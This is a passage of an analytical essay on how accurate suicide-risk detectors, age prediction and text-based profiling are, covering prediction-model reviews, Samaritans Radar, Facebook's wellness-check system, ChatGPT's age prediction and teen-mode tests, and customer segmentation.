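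If the errors are related, both programs could succeed for anywhere from 50% to 70% of these minors. The figure would be close to 70% if both programs missed the same teenagers, for example those who write formally and describe distress in a guarded way. It would be closer to 50% if slang that reveals a writer's age also made the risk harder to recognise.

False alerts also accumulate when a platform combines a risk detector with a program that infers age. Suppose 200,000 of the 1,000,000 users are minors, one person in 1,000 is at risk at every age, the risk detector has 90% specificity, and the age program mistakes 20% of adults for minors. The platform would then raise about 32,200 alerts about supposed minors. Half of them would concern adults, and only 112 would concern minors at risk. If the platform contacted a parent after each alert, it would do so for about 16,100 adults.

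Chaining helps when the second step checks the first. Suppose human reviewers read the posts of all 100,500 people flagged in the first column of the table, confirm 80% of the true cases and clear 95% of the others. The positive predictive value rises from 0.6% to 8.8%. But the platform then finds 48% of at-risk people instead of 60%, and the reviews take almost 8,400 hours at five minutes each.

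### What reviews of prediction models found

Most evidence on predicting later suicidal behaviour comes from models that use health records, which contain diagnoses and past attempts that a social media detector would have to infer. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but for most models, no more than 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide.

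Machine learning has not removed the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of machine-learning models. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models found 45% of suicides and 46% of hospital-treated self-harm at 95% specificity. The positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm.

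The 6% figure is for patients among whom 0.7% die by suicide in a year, about 70 times the rate in the general population. Spittal and colleagues calculated how a model with a given likelihood ratio would perform in other populations. The models they reviewed had average ratios between 6.5 and 9.9, so the third column slightly overstates their performance.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Positive predictive value, ratio of 10 | Positive predictive value, ratio of 50 |
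|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 16.9% | 50.5% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% | 90.5% |

Two of the reviewed studies show the effect of the base rate. A South Korean model that screened the general population using insurance data found 66% of suicides, but only 0.3% of the people it flagged died by suicide. A model for a French emergency department was tested on 390 patients, a quarter of whom were cases, and 97% of the patients it flagged were cases.

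Looking only at patients known to be at high risk helps less than the bottom row suggests. Staff mostly need to know who is in danger over the next days or weeks, and harm is rarer over that period than over a year. Spittal and colleagues give the example of patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, of whom 6.5% self-harm within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks.

The share of cases a model finds also depends on study design. In case-control studies, researchers choose the cases and the comparison group, and often make them equal in size. Models for self-harm found 82% of cases in these studies, compared with 46% in studies that followed whole groups of patients. Most social media detectors, including the one Benton and colleagues built, come from studies closer to the case-control design.

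### A more favourable reading of the same models

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and reached a more hopeful conclusion. When researchers tested models on new groups of patients, the median AUC was 0.81, similar to that of models doctors use for heart and lung disease. Five models also gave reasonably accurate probabilities. Seyedsalehi and colleagues call blanket criticism of such models "not evidence-based". But only 14 of the 167 models had been tested on new patients, and all 167 came from studies at high risk of bias.

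The two 2025 reviews disagree mainly about which numbers matter. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, and a model can rank them well even if most of the people it ranks highest never attempt suicide. Simon and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, developed four of the five models that Seyedsalehi and colleagues favour. The top 5% of risk scores for visits to mental health specialists accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths. Within 90 days, 5.4% of the patients with these scores attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide.

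About one in 385 of these patients later dies by suicide, and a service that contacted them all would still miss more than half of the deaths. About one in 19 later attempts suicide, so the same alert may be worthwhile for preventing attempts but far too imprecise for preventing deaths.

More complex models have improved prediction only slightly. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed and colleagues, 2023) compared a simple model of attempts after such visits with a combination of three models that used more detailed timing information. For the top 1% of scores, the combination raised the positive predictive value from 10.4% to 11.1% and sensitivity from 16.0% to 18.2%.

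Incomplete records may make the models look worse than they are. Garg and colleagues cite an estimate that billing codes capture about 19% of suicide attempts, which implies that some apparent false alarms were correct. If a study counted only coded attempts, and uncoded attempts were spread among patients in the same way, a measured positive predictive value of 5% would really be about 26%. The number of missed cases is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many unrecorded attempts happened among people the model did not flag.

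### Results for social media and young people

García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, reviewed 18 studies that used social media to detect suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They judged 13 to be at high risk of bias and the other five to be at unclear risk. One program reached 98% accuracy on 57,306 texts, about half of them suicidal. Its reported precision and sensitivity imply a specificity of about 98.8%. If one text in 1,000 were suicidal, about 8% of its alerts would be correct.

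Studies that asked users about their own suicidal thoughts had less impressive results. A program that used the posts of 142 Instagram users in Hawaii identified 52% of those with current suicidal thoughts, at a specificity of 92%. Its positive predictive value was 65% in this sample, where 23% of participants had such thoughts, but would be about 21% in a population where 4% did. The 21% figure does not apply to suicide attempts or deaths, which are much rarer than suicidal thoughts.

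*Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (2026), a review of 136 studies, found that researchers most often based their labels on the platform or community where a person posted and did little to check them against clinical assessments. A positive predictive value calculated from such labels could therefore be higher or lower than the share of flagged people who are at risk.

Alerts for depression are right more often because depression is more common. In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found an average positive predictive value of 78% and a sensitivity of 76% across studies. Assuming half the people in a typical study were depressed, the same programs would have a positive predictive value of about 20% in a population where 6.7% are depressed, the American rate that Amir and colleagues used.

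*Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* (2026) reports on three models in a national study of teenagers. Their AUC was about 0.86 and their accuracy 95% to 96%, but they found only 30% to 34% of the attempts, and 23% to 27% of their alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 2.7% of the teenagers had attempted suicide, so a program that flagged nobody would have been about 97% accurate.

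### When a low positive predictive value is good enough

In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024), Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that a low positive predictive value may be acceptable if a high-risk label does no harm and the help has other benefits, and that the right cut-off depends on what is done in response. Similarly, a doctor may offer a cheap and safe vaccine to a thousand people to protect one.

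The reasoning can be written as a rule. Let p be the probability that a person is at risk, B the benefit of acting on a true alert, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C / (B + C)

If a true alert does 99 times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold is 1%, and at 999 times it is 0.1%. For the detector in the first table, alerts at 90% specificity are worthwhile as a group only if a true one does at least 167 times as much good as a false one does harm. At 99% specificity, 17 times is enough.

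The rule applies to each person, so the average probability among the people flagged can mislead. If that average is 5.7%, those just above the cut-off may have a probability of 1%, and contacting them may do more harm than good. The probabilities also have to be accurate. When researchers tested the models by Simon and colleagues on later patients, the predicted risk of death for the top 0.5% of scores was two to four times the actual risk.

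In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) estimated the accuracy thresholds for American primary care. They used trial evidence for each of two responses, and counted a response as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per year of healthy life gained.

| | Follow-up by phone | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
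|---|---|---|
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Health care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Positive predictive value needed, attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Positive predictive value needed, deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

Several existing models, including Simon and colleagues' model, exceed these thresholds. The hypothetical detector with 90% specificity falls just short of the lowest threshold for attempts. If all 1,000 cases were future attempts and everyone flagged accepted the calls, phone follow-up for those 100,500 people would prevent about 102 attempts.

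The thresholds are probably too low for alerts based on social media. Ross and colleagues assumed that 99.4% of patients would accept the calls, a figure from a trial with military personnel who had suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide. People may be less willing when a platform contacts them unasked. For false alarms, the study counted the money and time spent on a short appointment for everyone flagged ($76 for the health service and $16 for the patient's time) and on calls or therapy for those who accepted them. It did not count fear, embarrassment or lost trust separately.

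### If the response is harmless, why not offer it to everyone?

The argument for gentle responses also weakens the case for a detector. When C is close to zero, the threshold is too, and following the rule means offering help to everyone. A platform could show a helpline number to all its users without inferring anyone's risk, age or dialect.

*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* (2025) reports the net benefit of a model for people receiving treatment for opioid dependence. Net benefit is the number of true alerts minus C/B times the number of false alerts, all divided by the number of people. Up to a threshold of 0.06%, the model did no better than screening everyone. Above that it did better, but by a threshold of 10% its net benefit was close to zero.

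A detector is therefore most useful when help is too expensive to offer to everyone but not so harmful that it requires near certainty. Spittal and colleagues doubt that suicide prevention in hospitals meets these conditions. They point out that several treatments reduce repeated self-harm without anyone first sorting patients by risk, and they recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm. This works for those patients but does not help people who have never sought care, and finding such people was the original reason for looking at social media.

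### What happens after an alert

Shortreed and colleagues warn that police "wellness" checks and involuntary detention can harm people and that the harm may differ between groups. They consider the models too imprecise to justify coercion, although a model could still guide low-risk responses. A police visit raises C because most of the people visited are not at risk. It can also lower B, since the visit may frighten someone who is at risk and discourage them from asking for help again.

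Alerts could also make people write less openly. García-Martínez and colleagues note that many people describe their distress online partly because it feels anonymous or informal, and that automated detection could undermine that feeling. This effect is plausible but has not been measured, and it would reduce the detector's sensitivity. If one at-risk person in ten stopped posting anything revealing, a detector that had found 60% of at-risk people would find 54%. Friends who might have noticed the posts would also lose the chance to help.

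Spittal and colleagues worry that a low-risk label falsely reassures staff, because more than half of later self-harm and suicides happen among patients with that label.

Even a gentle response can do harm. Simon and colleagues later ran a randomised trial, *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), with outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. The trial offered one group regular contact from a care manager and another a short online course in coping skills, while a third had only usual care. Over 18 months, the rate of self-harm was 29% higher in the group offered the course than in the usual-care group, with an uncertainty range from 2% to 64%. Offering care management made no significant difference.

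The trial does not show that identifying risk is pointless, as the researchers said (Psychiatric News, 2022). But the trial makes it unsafe to assume that B is positive just because an offer is kind. If a response harms the people at risk, B is negative, and even a perfectly accurate detector would not make that response worthwhile.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no trial, as of early 2024, that had tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025) tested an earlier step, how to warn doctors, with 561 patients whom a model had rated as high risk. Doctors were more likely to assess a patient's risk in person when a pop-up warning interrupted them than when the warning appeared passively in the record. But doctors who are interrupted by many false alarms may start to ignore all warnings.

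*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a larger test in three American health systems. Clinics start using a risk model at different times so that researchers can compare clinics with and without it. Under usual care, screening can end when a patient skips the questionnaire or denies having suicidal thoughts. A model that uses health records can still flag that patient, and the trial will test whether adding it improves care.

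## Systems that have been deployed

Some organisations have deployed detectors without waiting for trials like the one planned in the American clinics. Samaritans Radar, an app from 2014, searched tweets for signs of distress. Since 2017 Facebook has run a much larger system that can lead to a call to the emergency services. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT, which helps determine who gets the protections meant for teenagers but does not look for suicide risk.

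| | Samaritans Radar | Facebook's system | ChatGPT's age prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it uses | Public tweets | Posts, comments, live videos | Account activity, general topics of conversation |
| What it infers | Whether a tweet suggests distress | Whether a post expresses suicidal thoughts | Whether the user is under 18 |
| Who learns the result | Followers who signed up | Facebook's reviewers, sometimes emergency services | The user |
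| Did people agree? | Nobody asked the writers | Nobody asked users separately | Nobody asks first, but users can object or prove their age |

Of the three systems, only ChatGPT's infers age from text, and it uses other signals too. Neither Samaritans nor Facebook lists the writer's age, gender or dialect among its detector's inputs, and OpenAI mentions only age. Companies don't publish everything about such systems, but nothing published about these three suggests that inferring gender or dialect helped prevent a suicide.

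### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity best known for its helpline, launched the Radar app on 29 October 2014. For each Twitter user who signed up, the app compared the public tweets of everyone that user followed with a list of phrases. The phrases included "help me" and "need someone to talk to", according to BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. When a tweet matched, the app emailed the subscriber the tweet and guidance on offering support.

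Samaritans wanted its app to give people a second chance to see a friend's worrying tweet. The charity says it drew on a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of at-risk tweets and suicide rates. That is weak support for an app that flags individuals, because the two rates can rise and fall together even if most flagged tweets come from people who are in no danger.

Subscribers agreed to the monitoring, but the people who wrote the tweets were neither notified nor asked for consent. ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* reported that people could opt out by sending the charity a direct message, but they first had to hear that the app existed.

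A petition against Radar warned that stalkers and bullies could use it to find out when their targets were especially low. The tweets were already public, but a bully who follows 500 people doesn't read everything they post. Radar would have scanned the tweets and emailed the bully when a target seemed low. It didn't check that a subscriber was a friend. Critics also told Samaritans that people would censor their tweets, a worry García-Martínez and colleagues have about detection in general, but nobody measured how many people did.

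The app also made plain mistakes, and some Twitter users mocked its false alarms.

Samaritans defended the app for about a week. The charity had taken legal advice and concluded that Radar complied with the Data Protection Act, according to Civil Society's *Samaritans pulls controversial Twitter Radar app*, and it was in talks with the regulator. Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers, thought the charity had released the app without properly assessing its effect on privacy. Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and apologised a week later. It closed the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

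*Social Media Suicide Watch* (Prothro, 2025) compares Radar with a therapist. A patient who mentions suicidal thoughts knows who is listening and has heard in advance when the therapist must tell someone else, while the people whose posts Radar scanned knew neither. Prothro would keep the scanning of public posts but alert the writer first, offering a choice of calling a helpline, contacting emergency services or reaching a person they trust. The app would need the writer's permission to share anything with a psychiatrist or a parent. Prothro also wants formal studies to show, before launch, that such an app reduces suicide attempts.

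This design fixes the worst problem, because bullies are no longer alerted. It probably gives up some of the benefit, since the people hardest to reach may ignore a message from an app, and a friend who would have noticed an alert no longer gets one. Those studies would have to measure which effect is larger.

### How Facebook's system scores a post

For years Facebook had relied on users to report worrying posts by their friends, but they reported many posts too late or not at all. The company first tried searching for keywords, much as Radar had, but found that people often use the same words when exaggerating, for instance about homework. So it turned to machine learning, in steps that Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) describes.

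Facebook's system uses one linear classifier to score the n-grams in a post and another to score those in its comments. Neural networks then score both texts again, and another network, trained on comments from posts that reviewers had escalated for possible in-person help, scores each comment separately. The system condenses these comment scores into a few numbers, such as the highest and the average. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then combines all the scores with the time of day, the day of the week, the type of post and the number of reactions. In the best version, the text accounted for 80% of the weight and these other factors for 20%.

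Comments on a post are useful to Facebook's system because friends know the writer. Under posts that reviewers judged to be emergencies, people tended to ask where the writer was, while under less urgent ones they tended to offer a phone call. The system has less information about someone whose friends don't comment or who has no friends on the site, and isolated people are among those a suicide-prevention tool most needs to find. Facebook has not said how well the system works for them.

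The training labels came from posts that users had reported and from Facebook reviewers' decisions about them. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes the step that made the classifier usable. The team had few positive examples and a practically endless supply of harmless posts, and training on those did not teach the classifier to recognise exaggeration. The engineers then used a much smaller set of negative examples, the posts that users had reported but reviewers had cleared. Many of these were exaggerations like those about homework.

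Facebook used a mix of single-language and multilingual classifiers, so that data from languages with more training examples could improve results in languages with fewer. Facebook mentions languages but not dialects, and the classifiers could still miss a Moroccan idiom that appears in few training posts.

### From a flag to a police visit

If a post scores high enough, a trained reviewer reads it. Posts that users report go through the same review. When the reviewer thinks the writer may be at risk, Facebook shows that person helpline numbers and a suggestion to contact a friend. When the danger seems imminent, staff may call local emergency services, who can visit the person for what American police call a wellness check. In the United States the call usually goes to a 911 centre, and software helps locate the person, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict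 suicide risk* (2018).

Facebook has published several counts of these checks. Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, reported over 100 in a month. Card put the total at over 1,000 in September 2018. Two months later Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, gave 3,500 for the past year, or about ten a day. Card's "over 1,000" was probably a cautious figure that had gone out of date, because if both totals were exact, the rate would have jumped to nearly 40 a day that autumn. None of the counts includes checks prompted by another user's report.

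Even the largest count is small compared with the number of suicide attempts. Card cites nearly 45,000 suicides a year in the United States. WHO's global ratio of more than 20 attempts for every death would imply about 900,000 US attempts a year. If all 3,500 checks had reached Americans about to attempt suicide, they would have covered less than 0.4% of those attempts. The gentler response of showing people where to get help presumably reaches far more people, but Facebook's figures don't include it.

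The published figures that sound most like accuracy leave out posts that nobody noticed. *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) reports that in 2020 the company's technology found over 90% of the suicide and self-harm content it acted on before anyone reported it. If Facebook acted on 1,000 posts, 900 of them found by its software, and nobody noticed another 5,000 posts by people at risk, the published figure would be 90% but the software's sensitivity would be 15%. The same limitation applies to Mosseri's other figure, that the software had detected more than 80% of the American accounts that staff referred to local organisations and emergency services between August and October 2020.

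In 2018, Facebook would not say how many of the 3,500 checks turned out to be real emergencies. Davis argued that too much detail might let people game the system. That is a fair reason for keeping the trigger phrases secret, but not for hiding the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that were right), because knowing it would not help anyone evade the detector.

### What outside experts objected to

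Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar, argued in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019) that Facebook's suicide prediction system was bound to be inaccurate because the company never learns whether the users it flags later attempt suicide. Hospitals can look this up for their patients. Facebook knows only that a friend reported a post and that a reviewer took it seriously, so the classifier learns to predict reviewers' judgments. If reviewers tend to misread some group's way of writing, the classifier will learn the same mistakes.

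Marks was most worried about police visits, which can lead to a warrantless search of the person's home, a violent confrontation or involuntary treatment. Facebook's predictions also fell outside the rules that apply to doctors and medical researchers. He wanted the company to monitor suicide risk only in very limited circumstances, such as live video of an attempt.

In an opinion paper, Ian Barnett and John Torous called Facebook's work innovative but said it should meet the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent, as CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* reported. Torous said the average user might not know about the screening. By Marks's account, they also proposed adding a personal model for each user to track that person's risk over time. This would mean keeping a mental health profile of everyone,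 whereas Facebook said that it scored pieces of content, not people, and deleted low scores within 30 days.

Marks also thought it wouldn't work, because people who attempt suicide on impulse may leave no warning in their history. The Dutch forum study gives Barnett and Torous some support, since its predictions improved as a user's posts accumulated, up to about 15. But Marks's argument about labels is stronger, because adding more posts doesn't provide the missing outcomes.

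Facebook answered that detecting such posts was not collecting health data, since the technology does not measure anyone's overall suicide risk or mental health. That description of the software is accurate, but it makes little difference to someone whom the police visit because of a detected post. Ryan Calo, a law professor, worried instead that monitoring everyone accepts for suicide prevention would spread to other purposes. Davis had told the same reporters that Facebook was already experimenting with software to spot inappropriate contact between adults and minors.

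Consent got less discussion than accuracy. Celedonia, Minssen and Wilson wrote that the role of consent in platforms' suicide detection had "only been given cursory attention".

### Why Europeans got a different system

Facebook left out the European Union when it extended the software beyond the United States in 2017. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), Facebook approached the commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, in early 2019 with a plan to scan posts and notify police and voluntary organisations about users at risk. The commission asked about the legal basis and about safeguards for special category data. Facebook said it would rely on a public interest exemption. The commission suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities first, and Facebook agreed that it had more work to do.

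In late 2020 Facebook proposed a narrower use of the software, only to remove content that broke its rules. The commission had no significant concerns about that. From November 2020 the software could hide a European's post from recommendations, or delete it when its confidence score was very high. A post reached a reviewer who might offer the writer help only if another user reported it.

Having a person read the post, the most important safeguard elsewhere, was what caused trouble in Europe. Tara Hopkins, Instagram's policy director there, explained in The Independent's *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content* that regulators might regard a reviewer's decision to send someone support as a "mental health assessment", and so as special category data. This is hard to reconcile with Facebook's claim that it was not collecting health data, since it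 would hardly have needed an exemption for special category data if it had been sure that it was handling none.

The compromise protected Europeans from unwanted police visits, but it may have made some of them harder to help, because deleting a post hides it from friends as well as strangers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, publishes a statement in which Daniel Reidenberg of the suicide prevention charity SAVE says that when such a post is removed, a chance to save someone is lost.

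In April 2022, after talks with the UK's health department and privacy regulator, Meta began sending UK posts suspected of showing suicide risk to reviewers, who could refer people to organisations such as Samaritans or call the emergency services. The EU was still excluded. Meta's *Suicide prevention* now says that the technology can bring people help "in many countries", but doesn't list them.

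The rest of the process looks much the same as in 2018. Software flags or ranks posts and live videos, a reviewer decides, and in serious cases staff call the emergency services. But Meta has marked its older descriptions of the classifier as possibly out of date, so the details of the scoring may have changed. Meta has also begun alerting parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide or self-harm within a short time. These alerts don't depend on inferring anyone's age, because the supervised account is already linked to the parents.

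### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI cannot count on every user having a supervised account, so it estimates users' ages. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (20 January 2026) describes a model that uses how long an account has existed, the hours when its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user has given. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces content such as gore, depictions of self-harm and sexual or romantic role play. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it gives them the teenage version.

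None of the signals in that announcement is clearly the text of a conversation, but OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, lists "general topics you talk about" as an example, along with the times of day someone uses ChatGPT and the age of the account. Both lists are only examples, so topics may have counted from the start. OpenAI doesn't say how it identifies the topics, whether writing style matters, or how much weight each signal gets, and neither document gives an error rate.

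An age estimate can change, and it can override the age a user has given. An account registered to an adult can later move into the teenage version, and the user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

OpenAI presents ChatGPT's age prediction as part of its plans for teenage safety and as a way to "treat adults like adults". TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the rollout came ahead of a planned adult mode, which would make it commercially useful to know which users are adults. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) noted that the company also faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits, so how much they influenced the rollout is a guess.

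### Adults in teen mode

Adults soon complained that ChatGPT was treating them as teenagers. TechRadar found that some of them were paying subscribers, and suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage subjects might be the cause. Users had made the same complaint about age estimation on YouTube and Instagram.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how common the mistake is, but even a small error rate would produce a lot of angry posts. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If 900 million of them are adults, misjudging 1% of those adults would affect nine million people.

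An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager can keep using the teenage version or prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them. TechRadar understood that Persona sends OpenAI only a yes or no, but according to OpenAI's help page, Persona sends a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age.

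Many of the people who complained objected mainly that they had not asked anyone to guess their age, and that correcting the guess meant handing over a picture of their face. Users can also write to OpenAI to object to the use of their data for age prediction, but the selfie is the only quick remedy, and not every account can use it.

OpenAI's choice to err towards the teenage version makes sense under the rule for when to act on an alert if the restrictions do little harm to an adult and the protections do a teenager a lot of good. Both conditions depend on the protections working.

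### ChatGPT for Teens and the alerts to parents

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it switches on for every user it knows or believes to be under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chatbot should not use romantic language with them or imply that it has feelings. The product adds settings, instructions, classifiers and a study mode to the ordinary ChatGPT, rather than using a separate model.

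Since September 2025 parents have also been able to link their account to a teenager's. They cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI promises to notify them in "limited high-risk situations", and in August it added notifications related to eating disorders. An alert reaches a parent only if the family has linked the accounts, the software detects the danger, and somebody sees the message in time. The errors at each step add up.

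The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American children's media charity Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT and published the results on 7 October. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute gets some of its money from companies whose products it reviews, though it says they don't influence the results.

The institute had already run a full set of tests on teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it checked that its accounts were in the new mode and reran the same prompts, more than 4,000 in all. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an account from inside the institute, gives some of the figures.

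| Answers to prompts that clinicians said needed a crisis resource or referral | Before the launch | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |

Although other results got worse, ChatGPT more often told teenagers to talk to an adult they trusted, and it refused explicit sexual role play. It is unclear whether the launch caused the declines, because OpenAI may have changed other things in the same weeks. Only identical tests on adult accounts would separate the two. The number of prompts the clinicians picked out also matters, since a fall of ten points could be luck with 100 prompts but almost certainly not with 500.

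### The alerts that never came

Testers posing as teenagers talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. The conversations lasted between 15 minutes and an hour, and no parent received an alert. Across all its tests, the institute saw four alerts, all on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied after the tests that its systems can take several hours to become active on a newly linked account. That could explain many of the failures, because the testers used new accounts. Fowler answers that some failures happened well after that period, but does not say how many. Testers could settle this by linking some accounts, leaving them unused for a week, and only then raising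 suicide for the first time.

If the institute is right, the design has a reason, because an alert that waits for a pattern will frighten fewer parents over a dark joke. But it will also miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time, which is the case most parents would assume the alert is for. Even if OpenAI is right, families needed to know about the delay when they linked the accounts, not after somebody had tested it.

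### Thirteen, according to the chat

The institute also tested whether ChatGPT would notice a child using an adult's account. Over a week, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework from accounts registered to adults. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version. The testers then repeatedly told the chatbot that they were 13. Its replies reflected this, but the accounts stayed on the adult version.

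This result is strange for a system that is supposed to consider what people talk about. The research on chat histories suggests that age is hard to infer from indirect clues, and a week may be too short for a model that uses account age and the hours when people are active. But no inference is needed when a user says they are 13. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot and the age model are separate programs, and that what a user tells the chatbot has little or no effect on the age model.

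OpenAI may have a reason to discount a user's statement that they are 13, since adults also say this when they test the software, write fiction or ask on a child's behalf. But it could ask the user to verify their age, as it already does for accounts that its model has moved.

The test and the complaints from adults suggest that the age model mistakes some teenagers for adults and some adults for teenagers. Changing the cut-off alone would not fix both errors. The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the protections work, and Fowler would accept stronger age checks before anyone gets access. Those checks would mean collecting more selfies and IDs from everyone.

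OpenAI has released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. Fowler counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that the chatbot fed delusions or contributed to self-harm and suicide.

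## How customers are segmented from their text

ChatGPT's age model divides users into two groups that see different versions of the product. Customer segmentation does the same to sell things, usually with more groups and less careful checking of who belongs in each.

A shop first gathers text, such as reviews, posts about its products, customer support messages or chats with an online assistant, and links each text to a customer account where it can. Some of this text does not come from real customers. Barathi Ganesh notes that companies praise their own products through automatically generated accounts, and cites a count of 83 million fake accounts among 955 million monthly users. The shop then uses author profiling to infer traits. It also infers interests, which is often easier because people name the things they like.

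The simplest way to group customers is by rule, such as "women under 35 who have mentioned running". The other common way is clustering. In k-means clustering, the program describes each customer by a list of numbers, such as how often they mention running and how much they spend. It places a chosen number of centres among the customers, assigns each customer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its customers, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. An analyst who asks for five groups gets five, even if the customers differ only by degree. The analyst then names each group after looking at its typical members, for example "busy young mums", and the shop may treat everyone in the group as if the name fits them.

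Finally, the shop chooses a message, product or price for each group and measures the response. To test a tailored message properly, the shop shows it to a random selection of people in each group and shows the others the standard message.

### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers, half of them women, and two advertisements for the same shoes. After seeing ad A, 5% of women and 2% of men buy the shoes. After seeing ad B, 2% of women and 5% of men buy them. A program guesses each customer's gender from their reviews and is right for 80% of the women and 80% of the men.

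| | Labelled women, shown ad A | Labelled men, shown ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Men | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The shop shows 2,000 people the wrong ad and sells 440 pairs. It would sell 500 with perfect labels and 350 if it assigned the ads at random, so the labels deliver 60% of the possible gain. Noisy labels cause the same shrinkage in suicide-risk groups.

The difference between the segments shrinks too. If the shop shows ad A to everyone, 4.4% of customers labelled women and 2.6% of those labelled men buy, a gap of 1.8 percentage points when the real gap is 3. A test needs nearly three times as many customers to detect the smaller gap reliably, so the shop may wrongly conclude that its two ads appeal equally to everyone.

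Most shops, though, would run one ad that appeals reasonably well to everybody instead of choosing ads at random. If that ad sells to 4% of customers, it sells 400 pairs, and tailoring ads with the 80% accurate label sells only 40 more. If the label is less than two-thirds accurate, the tailored ads sell less than the general one.

### How accurate commercial segments are

Many companies buy ready-made segments from data brokers, which collect and sell information about people. The segments usually come from browsing records rather than text, but the reasoning is similar. A broker may label someone female for visiting make-up websites, or older for reading about retirement.

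Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, compared brokers' labels with what survey panel members had said about themselves. They report each segment's positive predictive value, the share of people in the segment who belonged there. The last column gives their estimate for people chosen at random.

| Segment | Average across brokers | Chosen at random |
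|---|---|---|
| Men | 42.3% | 50% |
| Men aged 25 to 54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

Of the people the brokers labeled as men, 42% were men, which is worse than a coin toss. Shared computers explain part of this, since the figure was 51% in households without children and 37% in households with them. The comparison also assumes that half the panel members were men. If only 40% were, the brokers' result would be about the same as chance, and their labels would still not be worth buying.

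The interest segments look better partly because they are so broad. Someone counted as interested in sport if they played, watched or wanted to read about any sport. The random figure for fitness is also a poor comparison, because it is the share of Australians active enough to benefit their health, not the share who like to read about fitness.

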